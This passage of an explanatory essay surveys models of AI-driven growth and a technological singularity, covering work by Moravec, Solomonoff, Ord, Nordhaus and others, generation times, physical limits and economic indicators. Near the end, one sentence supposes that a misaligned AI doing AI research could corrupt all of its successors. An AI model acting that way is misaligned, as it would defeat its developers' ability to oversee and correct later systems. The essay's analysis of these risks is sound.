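dA/dt = k × A^p

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of k × A^(p−1). If p is 1, the growth rate is constant. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises as A does, and each doubling takes only 1/2^(p−1) as long as the one before. In the table p is 1.5, so the first doubling takes 7 months, the second 5 and the third 3.5. There are infinitely many doublings, but because each takes 71% as long as the last, all of them together take only 24 months. If A starts at A₀, the singularity comes at:

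t = 1/((p − 1) × k × A₀^(p−1))

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed, to his surprise, that growth reaches infinity in finite time for any exponent p above 1, though it takes longer as p gets closer to 1. If k and A₀ are both 1, it takes 1 year when p is 2, 10 years when p is 1.1, and 100 years when p is 1.01.

The standard model of AI research has the same form when AI does all the work, and p is above 1 whenever r, the return to research effort, is above 1. In the earlier example, where r is 1.2, p is 1.1. The first ten doublings then take 45 months, and the infinitely many that follow take another 45 months in total.

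### Population and self-designing computers

The best-known historical case for hyperbolic growth is about population. Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that a larger population has more talented people to improve technology, and that better technology then supports a larger population. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, sets out the equations. Kremer assumed that technology's growth rate is proportional to population, and that population always rises until people have just enough to live on. The result is:

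dL/dt = c × L²

Here L is population and c is a constant, so p is 2. If population grows by 0.5% a year when there are a billion people, it grows by 1% a year when there are two billion. The first doubling takes 100 years, the second 50 and the third 25, and population becomes infinite after 200 years. Kremer found that population growth over the last million years had roughly followed this hyperbolic pattern, but it fell away from the pattern in the 1970s, well before the singularity.

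Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, applied similar reasoning to computers. The simplest version of the example comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). Suppose AI designs computer chips, and the first doubling of chip speed takes 2 years. The AI now runs on chips that are twice as fast, so it completes the next doubling in 1 year, the one after that in half a year, and so on:

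2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the chips are 1,024 times as fast and the singularity is a day and a half away.

The original version also included a budget. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and would halve every two years once there were as many AI computer scientists as human ones. He guessed that 10,000 machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost $100 million by about 2025. If someone spent $10 million a year on such machines, the equations would reach infinity after about 11 years. With ten times the budget it would take 4.6 years, and with a tenth of the budget 21.5 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore increases the time to infinity less than fivefold, because most of the growth in these equations comes from the loop rather than the money.

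In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) modeled how computer speed could reach a singularity if computers, rather than people, did the research. He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as it did under Moore's law. If computers add to it at a rate proportional to their own speed, speed grows as 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

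Economists still build models in which the economy grows to infinite size in a finite time. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), for example, this happens as long as the savings rate stays above some positive minimum.

### Growth that accelerates but never becomes infinite

In the equation with A^p, growth is either exponential or slower, or it leads to a singularity. There is nothing in between. Ord points out that this comes from the choice of equation, and considers any rule of the form dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb takes:

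time to reach infinity = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A singularity occurs only if this total is finite. The total is infinite when f(A) is A log(A), which produces doubly exponential growth, but finite when f(A) is A(log A)², which produces a singularity. Moravec had found the same borderline in 2003.

Ord thinks the combined contribution of A AI researchers could realistically be proportional to A log(A). This would happen if each researcher's contribution were proportional to log(A) because they learn a little from one another. Going from a thousand researchers to a million would then make each of them twice as productive, but duplicated work or harder problems could easily cancel this benefit.

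Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, also preferred A log(A). Ord notes that Kurzweil thought a literal singularity unlikely because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

### Why each round would have to get shorter

All these equations assume that each improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, an AI company trains a model, uses it for research and then trains another. Ord compares this cycle to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the microphone and loudspeaker are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are often too short to notice. The steps in AI development can last months.

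Suppose each round of improvement takes three months and adds A² to capability.

| Months | Capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 42 |
| 12 | 1,806 |
| 15 | 3.3 million |
| 18 | 11 trillion |

In the matching continuous equation, capability would reach infinity after three months. If improvement happens in rounds, capability still grows very fast, but it is finite on every date because only a finite number of rounds have happened by then and each added a finite amount.

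Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that growth in rounds reaches a singularity only if it meets two conditions:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit in before some date.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

The first condition requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. Suppose the first round takes a year. If the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, about 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years, but no finite period is long enough for infinitely many. If the second takes a quarter of a year, the third a ninth of a year and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into about 20 months.

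If rounds shorten too slowly, there is no singularity, however large the gains. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n as long as the first and multiplies A by 2^A, but this never produces a singularity. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first and adds only 1/n to A, a singularity arrives after about 100 times the length of the first round.

Any fixed minimum length for a round therefore rules out a singularity. If a round can never take less than a month, there can be at most 120 rounds in ten years, and 120 finite gains can't add up to infinity. In Solomonoff's example, if no doubling can take less than three months, the first four doublings take 3.75 years. After that, chip speed grows exponentially at 16-fold a year, which is far faster than chips have ever improved.

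A company could use some of its software gains to shorten its training runs. Davidson and Houlden reached much the same conclusions when they modelled this retraining time. But Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually. In a much shorter loop, an agent can rewrite its own control program in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of improvements unless the underlying model changed too. Replacing the machines that print chips can take decades.

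A literal singularity is very unlikely if AI keeps improving in rounds like these. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and Ord considers this the default when each round's gain grows more than proportionally with capability.

### Why a model can be useful even if it breaks

Showing that infinite growth is impossible does little to refute most singularity models, because the people who proposed them don't expect it either. Solomonoff wrote in 1985 that an infinity in science usually means the equations are becoming invalid. He still expected the AI research community to grow at least 100-fold in 11 years. Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" and notes that few people, if any, find the one involving infinite progress plausible.

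Ord argues that a hyperbolic model of growth can be useful even if it eventually fails, just as an exponential equation can describe an animal population well for years before the food runs out. If a hyperbola matched AI progress over many orders of magnitude and then failed, it would still have described most of that growth better than an exponential.

That defence is reasonable, but in hyperbolic models most of the growth happens in the last moments, when small delays matter most. In Solomonoff's example, the eleventh doubling takes about 17 hours, and no factory could produce a new generation of chips that quickly. The model would probably fail after a few doublings rather than after many tenfold increases. Software has shorter delays than chips, so a hyperbola could describe software progress for longer.

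Some measures could also reach infinity without anything impossible happening. An AI that completed every task of a certain kind, however long, would have a 100% success rate and therefore an infinite time horizon on those tasks. Ord points out that such an AI might still be worse than people at skills the tasks didn't test, such as learning from a few examples.

### Physical and practical ceilings

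Physical limits rule out infinite growth but leave room for an enormous amount of it. Sandberg notes that a civilisation expanding at the speed of light could reach a volume of space that grows only with the cube of time, so anything that needs more and more material can't grow exponentially forever. The amount of information an object can hold is also limited, to around 10⁴³ bits for one kilogram within a radius of one metre.

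Energy is less of an obstacle than it appears, because computing has become much more efficient. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimated that the energy needed for a calculation had fallen about 10 trillion-fold since ENIAC, a 1940s computer.

AI would probably reach other limits first. Ord suggests that even the best possible neural network might fall far short of what other designs could do with the same compute, and that the best silicon chip might be far from the physical limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need to run experiments and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead.

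A ceiling on software efficiency can end the acceleration long before software reaches it. Davidson and Houlden added a ceiling to their model because software would otherwise become infinitely efficient whenever r was above 1. They lowered r by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency, so that it reached zero at the ceiling. Suppose r starts at 1.2, their median, and the ceiling is 10¹¹ times the starting efficiency, the middle of their range. After about six doublings, a gain of roughly 70-fold, r falls below 1 and each doubling starts to take longer than the last, even though software could still become more than a billion times as efficient.

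Ord combines the two kinds of limit into a plausible sequence. Progress is exponential while people do the research. It accelerates as AI takes over and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, then levels off near a ceiling.

### Looking for signs of a singularity

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes estimating p directly, by measuring how much faster AI improves when its capability rises by 1%. To support a claim of a singularity, p would have to be above 1 during a period when limits such as memory, power and cooling weren't holding progress back.

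An estimate of p above 1 would be evidence of acceleration but couldn't establish that a singularity was coming. When growth follows A log(A), p is 1 + 1/ln A, which is always above 1 even though A never becomes infinite. Ord gives another example, in which AI improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this pattern continued, capability would rise about 310-fold in a year without a singularity. An estimate from one period also can't show what will happen later. Ord therefore suggests that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times, since these limit how explosive growth can become.

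The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs in the wider economy instead. He defines an "economic singularity" as growth of more than 20% a year, which is much less extreme than a mathematical singularity. In his model, this depends on whether computers and software can replace other inputs easily enough to put the elasticity of substitution above 1. In one simulation, he set the elasticity at 1.25 and assumed that technology made capital 10% more productive each year. Growth took about 70 years to become explosive.

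Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to the United States, publishing the final version of his paper in 2021. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since updated three of them and dropped the rest.

| Sign of an economic singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford's finding, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to measure |
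| Productivity growth is rising | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but it would reach the threshold around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped because the ratio might fall instead |
| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | Yes, but the threshold is over 100 years away | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
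| Official figures are missing rapid productivity growth | No | Dropped for now as too hard to measure |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators and found strong evidence in two, mild evidence in four and neutral evidence in six. It concluded that there was no decisive evidence of a transformation. The two strong results are weaker than they sound because capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock were both rising long before modern AI. The lab compares each indicator with its 2010 level, so an old trend can count as strong evidence just by continuing.

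These tests are better at showing whether AI has already transformed the economy than whether it is about to. AI could greatly accelerate a company's own research before national productivity figures changed. Nordhaus's dates also come from extending past trends at a steady pace, which is a poor way to forecast an accelerating process.

Investment may give an earlier signal because it depends on what companies expect. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* reports that the five largest American technology companies invested $380 billion in capital in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about twice as high. The companies risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow to match. In the paper's model, investment on this scale makes sense if a boom would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. That gain would be large but far short of a singularity, and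 the companies' expectations could be wrong.

### Dangerous speed without a singularity

The arguments against a literal singularity are strong, but they do little to rule out very rapid improvement in AI. Ord imagines AI making progress 10 times as fast without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

Many of the dangers depend on speed, and none of them requires growth to become infinite. AI capabilities could advance faster than safety research or a company's own deliberations. Each new model would be a larger jump from the last, so society would have less chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems. A misaligned AI that did AI research could also corrupt all of its successors.

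Faster progress would also widen the gap between companies. In the earlier example of 12-fold yearly growth, the leader had about 3.5 times as much effective compute as a lab six months behind. If progress were 10 times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the original rate, and the leader would have about 250,000 times as much effective compute.
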